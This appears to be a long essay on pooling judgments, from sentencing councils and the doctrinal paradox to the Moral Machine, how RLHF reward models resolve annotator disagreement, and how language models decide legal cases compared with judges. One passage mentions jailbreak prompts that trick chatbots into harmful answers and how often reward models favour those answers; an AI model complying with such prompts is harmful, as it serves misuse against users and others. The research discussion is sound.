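Some federal courts tried a milder form of pooling before the guidelines existed. By 1960, judges in Detroit were meeting in panels of three to discuss sentences before passing them, and courts in Brooklyn, Chicago and Oregon later set up similar "sentencing councils". *Reducing Disparity in Judicial Sentencing* (Sporer, 1980) describes the usual procedure. Each judge read the presentence reports and noted a sentence for every offender. At the meeting, the judge responsible for a case explained what he would do and why, and the others gave their own recommendations and reasons. He then chose the sentence and was not bound by their recommendations.

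Judges in sentencing councils changed their planned sentences in about a third of cases in Detroit and Chicago. In Brooklyn the share was a fifth in the early 1960s and 42% in 1973. But Sporer reports that Shari Seidman Diamond and Hans Zeisel's *Sentencing Councils* (1975), using an index of disparity they constructed, found a reduction of only about 10% in both Brooklyn and Chicago.

For comparison, if three judges make independent recommendations and the court imposes the average, the standard deviation of its sentences for the same case falls by 42% (1 − 1/√3). If each judge instead moved only about 15% of the way from his own sentence towards the panel's average, the standard deviation would fall by 10%. This comparison is rough, because Diamond and Zeisel's index may not behave like a standard deviation.

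The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) reports less encouraging results. It examined 8,520 cases from the 1950s and 1960s to see whether disparity changed when a court introduced a council. It looked separately at prison terms, probation terms and the share of defendants imprisoned, for up to five types of crime. The table shows the number of these categories in which disparity fell, stayed the same or rose.

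| Court | Fell | No change | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Detroit | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Brooklyn | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The researchers had not expected any increases. Their explanation was that Brooklyn's panels hurried through many cases while other judges waited their turn, and showed little concern when they disagreed. The judges may have learned exactly how they differed without trying to resolve their differences. Chicago's judges cared more about reaching agreement, and Chicago was the only court where disparity in sentence length did not rise in any category. The researchers treated this explanation as tentative because they had only three courts to compare.

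Both studies may be right. They cover different years, and discussion could bring judges slightly closer on the case in front of them while making their general views more distinct.

Sporer also tested councils in an experiment with 277 psychology students, who sentenced an armed robber. The standard deviation of sentences within groups of three averaged 3.1 years when students worked alone and wrote out their reasons, and 1.7 years when they discussed the case. Also discussing the purposes of punishment hardly reduced the spread further. Discussion may have affected students so much more than judges because students have less experience to defend.

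Agreement reached in this way is weak evidence that the group is right. Sporer based his predictions on Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary, but their estimates converged when they heard one another's answers.

Councils may be more useful for exposing judges to reasons they had overlooked. Judge Bright urged federal courts to revive the councils in *United States v. Ayala* in 2010, after the guidelines had become advisory. He argued that colleagues could warn a judge whose personal viewpoint was about to produce an unusual sentence, and that modern technology would let judges in distant courts take part. A judge who spares carers might hear that warning often, but she could also explain her reasons to the colleagues giving it.

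### When good reasons add up to a contradiction

Combining judges' reasons by vote can go wrong even when every judge reasons well. Suppose a court may show mercy only if the defendant is remorseful and prison would cause him exceptional hardship. Three judges accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Is he remorseful? | Would he suffer exceptional hardship? | Should the court show mercy? |
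|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judges refuse mercy by two to one if they vote on it directly, but grant it if they vote separately on remorse and hardship and then apply the rule that mercy requires both. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates it with a court deciding whether someone has breached a valid contract.

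They also give an example in which every member of a group rejects a conclusion that follows from the majority's views. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each claim.

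The jury theorem helps compare the two ways of voting on mercy. Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time on each of two questions, remorse and hardship, and all errors are independent. The table shows how often a panel of three would grant mercy.

| The defendant actually has | Vote on remorse and hardship | Vote on mercy itself |
|---|---|---|
| Both remorse and hardship | 42% | 30% |
| Only one of them | 23% | 15% |
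| Neither | 12% | 7% |

Voting on the reasons spares more of the defendants who qualify, but also more of those who don't. A court might prefer this method if it worries more about cruelty than undeserved leniency, and might vote on mercy directly if it worries more about undeserved leniency.

The paradox could also mislead a model trained to imitate the judges. If the clerk records the majority's view on each question, the file shows a remorseful defendant facing exceptional hardship who was refused mercy. The model would learn from such files that remorse and hardship together are sometimes not enough, although all three judges believe they are.

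### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem also affects methods other than majority voting. They assume that each person's judgments are complete (for each statement, the person accepts it or its negation), consistent (the person never accepts both) and deductively closed (the person accepts whatever follows from the statements they accept). The group's judgments should meet the same standards, and the method of combining individual judgments should satisfy three further conditions.

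- **Universal domain.** The method works for every possible combination of individual judgments that meet these standards.
- **Anonymity.** Exchanging the judgments of any two members makes no difference to the result.
- **Systematicity.** The group's view of each statement depends only on the members' views of that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No method can satisfy all of these requirements when two or more people judge two independent statements, their conjunction and its negation.

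The court of three shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group must treat alike any two statements with the same number of supporters. Two judges accept that the defendant is remorseful, two accept that he faces hardship, and two accept that these are not both true. The group must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting the third means holding that he is both remorseful and facing hardship, which contradicts rejecting the first two.

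A court can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the conditions. It could drop universal domain, the requirement that the procedure handle every combination of consistent individual views, if discussion brought the judges' views into a suitable pattern. Majority voting gives consistent results when an odd number of judges can be placed in a single order so that, on every question, all the judges who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle judge on every question. Judges who differed only in overall severity might fit this pattern, but in the Second Circuit experiment the order of severity changed from case to case.

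Dropping anonymity means giving one person the final say, much as the sentencing councils did. Dropping systematicity lets a court vote on remorse and hardship, then derive its decision from the results. The judges must then agree on which questions come first. One judge may conclude from the defendant's remorse that mercy is right, while another may doubt the remorse because she is so sure that mercy would be wrong.

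A court could also give up completeness by making a finding only when every judge agrees. In the example, it would then make no finding on remorse, hardship or mercy, and someone would have to choose a default sentence. List and Pettit consider the remaining options unattractive: tolerating contradictions, or refusing to accept what follows from the group's own views.

If the judges vote only on whether to grant mercy, they avoid a visible contradiction because the court makes no collective finding about the reasons. Each judge can still defend her own vote, as Hart's account of discretion requires, but the court as a whole cannot explain its decision to the defendant.

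### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website run from MIT, collected people's decisions without their reasons on a very large scale. Visitors chose between two possible outcomes of an accident involving a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In one case, if the car stays on course, it will crash into a wall and kill its three passengers, one of them a girl. If it swerves, it will instead kill an athlete and the dog he is walking across the road against the lights.

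In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people, to build a system that could decide for the car. The system fits a model to each person's choices and combines the models into a single summary. When the car faces a new dilemma, the system uses the summary to predict how everyone would rank the options, and holds a simulated election.

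The models assume that a voter gives each outcome an average value μ, a weighted sum of features such as the number and ages of the victims. The value varies randomly around μ each time, following a normal distribution. The voter prefers outcome a to outcome b with probability Φ(μₐ − μ_b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.5 gives 69%, and 1.5 gives 93%.

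Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with a summary of this form, the outcome with the highest average value wins or ties under most common voting rules. These include plurality, in which the outcome with the most first places wins, and Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. The system can therefore decide quickly and avoid a difficult dispute about voting rules.

But this also means the important choice comes earlier, when the system combines the individual models. Suppose the voters are the judges in the carer's court, and the system averages their values. The strict 60% favour 24 months by 0.5 and choose it 69% of the time. The lenient 40% favour 6 months by 1.5 and choose it 93% of the time. The average favours 6 months by 0.3 (0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.5), so the system gives every carer 6 months, although most judges usually choose 24 months.

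The minority wins here because its members choose more consistently. If both groups of judges were equally consistent, the system would give every carer 24 months, a result that fits the worry in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). But choosing more consistently need not mean caring more. Noothigattu and colleagues make a similar point about a system for allocating kidneys. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, that does not mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Models that score chatbot answers also turn many people's choices into one number, so they too contain a hidden voting rule.

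### The case for the system and the objections

Noothigattu and colleagues offer their system as a workable way for a machine to decide what to do when philosophers disagree. It would apply only when the car has no technical way left to avoid the accident and the law does not settle what it should do. They also cite the hope that pooling judgments will remove individuals' moral mistakes, which depends on the conditions of the jury theorem. The practical argument does not depend on those conditions, because a public vote may be fairer than leaving the decision to a car company's engineers even if neither group can claim to know the right answer.

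*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to this use of the data, noting that Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, had described the original survey as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose and say their work began when they realized the data could be used to automate decisions as well as to help explain them. Even so, a survey of what people choose can't settle what a car should do without further argument.

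The choices were also quick judgments about simplified cases. Visitors answered 14 questions on average, fewer than the few dozen that Noothigattu and colleagues suggest asking each voter. Random errors should largely cancel across a million people, but mistakes that most of them share will remain. The system also cannot distinguish a voter who spares a child because the child has longer to live from one who thinks adults owe children protection. These voters would disagree about a child with a terminal illness, but the recorded choices between healthy children and adults could not reveal that disagreement.

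Researchers have since used the survey's averages to grade language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. For each factor, it measured the average change in the probability of a choice when only that factor changed, then compared the model's nine averages with those of the human respondents. But if half the respondents always spared women and half always spared men, the human average for sex would be zero, and a model that ignored sex would match it exactly without sharing any respondent's preference.

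### Replies and successors in 2025 and 2026

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked people to talk through decisions about who should receive a kidney. Participants reasoned in such varied ways that models of their individual preferences were often inaccurate. The researchers warn that averaging these models cannot represent the group. They suggest combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate about policy.

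People also change their answers over time, which is the subject of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). A voter who reverses her choice a month later may have found a better reason or been distracted, and researchers who survey her only once cannot detect either.

*Accounting for Context* (2026) shows that a broad class of methods for combining judgments made in different circumstances violates the weak Pareto principle. This principle requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. The paper treats the violation as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled.

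Sentencing data could contain a Simpson's paradox. Suppose every judge in some court gives carers 6 months for minor fraud and 24 for serious fraud, and gives everyone else 12 and 36. If three-quarters of the carers have committed serious fraud, compared with a quarter of the others, carers receive 19.5 months on average and the others 18. A model that left out the seriousness of the fraud would predict longer sentences for carers, even though every judge gives them shorter sentences for equally serious fraud.

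Like Keswani and colleagues, *Accounting for Context* recommends collecting richer ethical information through structured dialogue and argument. Other researchers are still developing voting methods. For example, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) applies voting theory to collective consent.

Discussion supplies the reasons that a survey omits, but people who have talked to each other no longer judge independently. Sporer advised against having judges write down a sentence before a council met, because students who had done so ended up further apart. The same result is a good reason to have judges write down a sentence if the aim is to learn from them, along with their findings on questions such as remorse and hardship. The record would then show what each judge thought before hearing the others and which arguments changed her mind.

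## The people who rate answers for language models

The voting rule in a chatbot's training is harder to see than the one in a sentencing council or a simulated election. Companies turn a text-predicting model into an assistant largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on people's ratings of its answers. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading laboratories use this technique. When the raters disagree, training still has to resolve the disagreement by some rule, which the engineers may never have chosen.

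### From ratings to a trained assistant

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. Engineers use annotators' choices between pairs of answers to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

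P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to minimize log loss on the annotators' choices. If there are only two answers and 60% of annotators prefer A, A's lead settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the formula returns 60%, so the reward model still reflects the annotators' disagreement at this stage.

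The next step can remove it. Engineers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the original model gave A and B equally often. The trained model then gives A 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5, and 98% with β at 10. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature of the chess models.

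Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that an assistant trained without the penalty always gives the majority's answer, however narrow the majority. If 60% of annotators preferred 24 months for the carer and 40% preferred 6, a strongly trained assistant would almost always recommend 24.

### Measuring the annotators' discretion

Annotators have more discretion under some instructions than others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, contrast prescriptive instructions, which spell out what counts as a good answer, with descriptive ones, which let the annotator decide. In its early work on summaries, OpenAI gave annotators a detailed description of a good summary. Anthropic mostly let its annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its annotators were therefore more like Dworkin's sergeant who is told to pick any five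 men, while OpenAI's were more like the one told to pick his most experienced men.

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how annotators use this freedom. They compare annotators with judges but acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Higher courts can review a judge's decision, and precedents develop slowly, case by case. An annotator makes many small choices that nobody reviews, and training can then copy them into millions of conversations at once.

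Their method starts with a list of principles. For each pair of answers, they ask which answer fits each principle better, or whether neither does. If at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it, the principles are in consensus and the annotator needs no discretion. If two principles favour different answers, they conflict. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply to a patient, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either answer, the principles don't constrain the annotator's choice.

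Buyl and colleagues then calculate three things.

- **Arbitrariness** is how often an annotator chooses against a consensus of the principles. Tossing a coin would give 50%.
- **Supremacy** is how often the annotator's choice agrees with one principle when it conflicts with another. From these figures, they estimate a priority for each principle, much as chess ratings are estimated from the results of games.
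- **Discrepancy** is the share of pairs of principles that two annotators put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0%, and unrelated rankings give about 50%.

They applied these measures to the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and to PKU-SafeRLHF, another public collection of safety ratings, using 21 principles from the earlier Collective Constitutional AI project. The principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs. The table shows results for the human annotators and several models, with discrepancy measured against the human annotators' ranking.

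| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 assistant after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral assistant after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
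| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

In the HH data, no principle took priority in every conflict, but the human raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least weight to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect when people are rating harmlessness.

The reward models ranked the principles much as the humans did, but the assistants trained with those reward models did not. RLHF left the discrepancy of both assistants roughly unchanged. Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that human discretion may be lost between the reward model and the assistant. The result may also come from the test, which showed the assistants two answers and asked which was better. RLHF trains a model to write good answers, and a model could improve at that without getting better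 at comparing answers written by others.

The largest limitation is that GPT-4o supplied the verdict on every principle, which is why its own arbitrariness is close to zero. The human figure of 28.9% therefore measures how often annotators disagreed with GPT-4o's reading of principles they had not been given. GPT-4o was probably wrong in some cases, and some annotators were probably careless. Others may have noticed something that none of the 21 principles covered. The measure counts their judgments as arbitrary, though Aristotle would have called them equity.

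Buyl and colleagues also treat everyone who rated a dataset as a single annotator. As with the judges who spared carers, the figures therefore cannot show whether each annotator gives inconsistent ratings or whether annotators consistently disagree with each other.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when the ratings depend on information missing from the model's input. They call this information hidden context, and it may be the annotator's identity, her mood, or which question she was answering. They proved that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the other candidates.

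Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot what to do about a tenant who has fallen behind on rent while nursing a dying parent. The candidate answers are to begin eviction (A), allow three more months (B) or forgive the debt (C). The stricter 60% of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the more merciful 40% rank them B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same arithmetic, in which five people choose a favourite colour.

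| Answer | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evict | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B: three more months | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C: forgive the debt | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most annotators prefer eviction to either of the other answers, but three more months gets the higher score because its average win rate is higher. Training adjusts each answer's score until the win rate the formula predicts for it, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by average win rate. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for eviction, 1.55 for three more months and 0 for forgiveness. From these scores, the formula predicts that 42% of annotators prefer eviction to three more months, but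 60% actually do.

The merciful minority gets its first choice here, three more months, because everybody prefers it to forgiving the debt. If nobody had included forgiveness among the candidates, eviction would have won by 60% to 40%. Eviction would also win if the candidates included four versions of it and annotators chose among those versions at random, with each version averaging 0.54 against 0.52 for three more months. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies as a particular danger for language models, which easily produce many paraphrases of one answer.

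Strict annotators could also change the result by misreporting their views. If they all claimed to prefer forgiveness to three more months, the average for three more months would fall to 0.4 and eviction would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that real annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way.

A routine data-cleaning decision can matter just as much. Many companies have several people rate each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. The landlord would then be told to evict. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that engineers can also make the scores follow majority preferences by reweighting the training formula.

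The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every answer, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can sometimes make a model score one answer below another that every annotator likes less. Borda count therefore only approximately describes what reward models do with disagreement.

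Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 20 units. Showing it produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but it loses the comparison by 80% to 20%, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. A merciful minority that cares intensely is in the same position as the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn, however, that giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

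The same paper finds, however, that if hidden context is only noise, affecting all the answers in the same way, the fitted scores will normally rank them by average benefit. Whether the scores do so therefore depends largely on why annotators disagree.

### Mistakes, tastes and values

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that how engineers treat disagreement among annotators should depend on the task. They treat disagreement as noise when annotators count how often a name appears in a document, but as worth keeping when annotators draw on their own beliefs to identify sexist language. They add that even subjective tasks produce some plain mistakes, so knowing that a task is subjective isn't enough to tell which disagreements are worth keeping.

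*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree, using two datasets in which several people rated each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and judged what had divided the annotators. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers were a factor in only 14% and 24%. Other disagreements involved formatting, ambiguous requests, or whether and how to refuse.

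These findings count against treating all disagreement as error, but most of the differences were matters of taste, such as preferring a short answer about necklaces, rather than moral principle. The researchers also inferred the annotators' reasons from the text. Because nobody had rated the same pair twice, the researchers could not tell a passing whim from a settled preference.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared answers from a chatbot that remembered facts about its users, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where their original preference had been slight. Leaving ties aside, 68% is the rate expected if everyone had a real preference and expressed it correctly 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people who had the same preferences and were equally unreliable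 would also choose the same answer only 68% of the time, so people can disagree on about a third of pairs without differing in values.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger reversals. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version of it 0. When annotators rated pairs of prompts with the same meaning, about 17% of their scores differed by more than 30 points.

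The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. But an engineer who filters annotators for consistency will probably be left with stricter ones. If some of the inconsistent annotators were lenient for good reasons that they applied unevenly, like a judge who spares carers on four days out of ten, the filter would remove that leniency along with the carelessness.

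Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal why they made them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of answers and then justify each choice, but secretly showed them the rejected answer on some of the justification pages. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet. The experiment shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of the reason for a choice, though it does not show that the original choices were random.

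Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the clearest difference. Hard cases, where a rule conflicts with a reason for leniency, are probably among the close pairs. A company that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss that its model had lost what annotators expressed in those cases.

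### Methods that keep the disagreement

One alternative is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, without labelling which was which. On "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a spread and judged each answer by the low end did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

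Zhang and colleagues used similar models to find pairs of answers that divided annotators. Given one such pair and one that had not divided them, the models picked out the divisive pair 58 to 65% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance, and even the new models would miss many disagreements.

In the landlord's case, judging answers by the low end of annotators' ratings would probably favour giving the tenant three more months, since 40% of annotators rank eviction last and none rank an extension last. But this method protects any minority that objects strongly, so if a tenth of annotators thought it outrageous to let a tenant stay without paying, it could rule out the extension too.

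Other methods model the annotators themselves. Stanford researchers introduced Jury Learning in 2022. A developer chooses what kinds of people sit on an imaginary jury, and the model predicts how each juror would rate an item and combines the predictions. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) presents a newer model that trained about twice as fast as Jury Learning and matched or beat it on every dataset tested. Its advantage was largest on safety ratings, where annotators agreed least. However, some of the tests compared the average predicted rating with the average real one, and a model can predict the average correctly while mispredicting the annotators whose ratings are far from it.

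A jury helps a merciful minority only if people from that minority get seats and their ratings can affect the combined result. In a majority vote on a large panel, they would be outvoted. A developer could reserve half the seats for people who have nursed a dying relative. This would give their views more weight than their numbers would, but the choice would be made openly, and other people could object to it.

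*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each group. This predicted ratings better than either majority labels or a separate model for every annotator, and needed less computing than the separate models. But it could miss a group of lenient annotators if the cases they treat leniently are rare. Suppose lenient and strict annotators differ only about carers, who appear in a tenth of cases, and each rating matches the annotator's real preference 80% of the time. Two lenient annotators would then agree on 68% of cases, and a lenient and a strict one on 64.4%. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 cases rated by both annotators. With fewer, the method would probably put the lenient annotators in the same group as everyone else.

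Kim and colleagues want an assistant to give each group's preferred answer about as often as the group's share of the population. Comparisons do not always determine these shares, because different populations can produce the same results, so their method works out which shares are possible. In the landlord's case, the people who rank an answer first prefer it to every rival, so their share cannot exceed that answer's worst result in the table. The limits are 60% for eviction, 40% for three more months and 0% for forgiveness. Because these add up to 100%, each share must equal its limit. An exactly proportional assistant would tell 60% of landlords to evict and 40% to wait. This would fully preserve the minority's view, but whether a particular tenant kept his home would depend on a random draw.

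## Language models deciding cases that human judges have decided

Chatbots learn from many court opinions before any annotator rates their answers. To test what they learned from these opinions, researchers have given them cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. The best known of these cases is an appeal against a conviction for war crimes.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal closely based on a real one. Both sides agreed that a general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers' pay to an armed group in the Bosnian war, knowing that it was attacking civilians. An international tribunal had sentenced him to 27 years for aiding and abetting the group's crimes. The defence argued that aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed"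 at a crime, and the prosecution accepted that the general must go free if that was the law.

Each judge received one of the four versions of the file reproduced in the study's *Online Appendix*. Some judges read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who later chaired the United Serbia Party. Others read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. The latest precedent also varied. In some versions, the tribunal's appeal judges had just ruled, after a long discussion, that the law did not require specific direction. In others, they had just described it as part of the offence while explaining how aiding and abetting differs from another kind of liability.

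The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld Vuković's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than Horvat's. The law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's character.

The experiment was small, with 32 judges according to Spamann and Klöhn's working paper and 31 according to later papers, so about eight judges read each version. With about 16 judges per defendant, the gap comes to roughly seven votes. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments, but a sample of this size could easily miss a precedent effect of 20 points. A larger study makes a missed effect less of a concern. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave a version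 of the case to 299 judges in seven countries and could barely detect an effect of precedent. They estimated that it was smaller than the effect of the defendant's attributes or of an arbitrary sentence length mentioned in the file.

### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the American experiment with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant did not, the opposite of the judges' results. The model behaved more like 91 students at elite US law schools who had decided the same case. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024) reports that the students followed the law and showed little sympathy. They also consulted different documents than the judges did and gave different reasons.

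Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary of the work, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which Claude drafted and they edited, the model acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary takes this as a sign that formalism, or strict adherence to legal rules, is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because a failed prompt shows only that one kind of instruction did not work.

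The 31 judges also had different careers and opinions, whereas running GPT-4o many times is more like asking one judge to decide the same case over and over. The results therefore describe how GPT-4o tends to decide, not how language models in general do.

### Choosing the law for a car accident

A second experiment tested whether judges follow the law more closely when it is a rule rather than a standard. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern a dispute over a car accident. Some had to apply an old rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply a modern standard that selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which leaves more room for judgment.

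Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did. They found no evidence that judges favoured the more sympathetic party. In a later summary, Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs, and that those who were supposed to use the modern standard tended to reach the result the old rule required.

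Posner and Saran gave this case to newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally expected answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models departed from that answer, as judges had. Posner and Saran see a trend towards stricter formalism as models improve, but two leading models are limited evidence of a trend, and their developers have since replaced both.

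The perfect score is most informative where the law was a rule, because a judge who misapplies a clear rule has made a mistake. Where the law was a standard, Posner and Saran also count any departure from the surface reading of the doctrine as an error, but they accept that the judge may have been using discretion the standard gave her. A model that gives the same answer every time may have applied the standard correctly or treated it as a rule.

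### Why the models follow doctrine

Posner's own explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind the decisions, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture he gave in April 2026. The war-crimes experiment fits this explanation well, because the defendant's identity swayed many judges but appeared in none of their reasons. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn that precedent settles appeals and that the defendant's character is irrelevant. Law students also learn mostly from opinions, which may be why GPT-4o resembled them.

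This would also explain why asking GPT-4o to predict the judges' ruling made no difference. If it had learned how judges vote as well as how they write, it should have predicted that they would treat Horvat more leniently.

The other possible cause is the later training on annotators' ratings. It teaches models to follow instructions, and a model told to act as an appeal judge may treat this as an instruction to apply only the law. The best evidence for this is *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

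The models switched so easily that they must have learned more than doctrine. They could evidently decide on grounds of fairness, but they weighed fairness against a rule only when something in the prompt led them to. Katz and Zamir had slightly more success with such prompts than Posner and Saran. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

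Katz and Zamir's human results are less certain because they come from short written scenarios. Holste and Spamann (2025) argue in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that only fairly realistic experiments with real judges are likely to reveal how judges behave in court.

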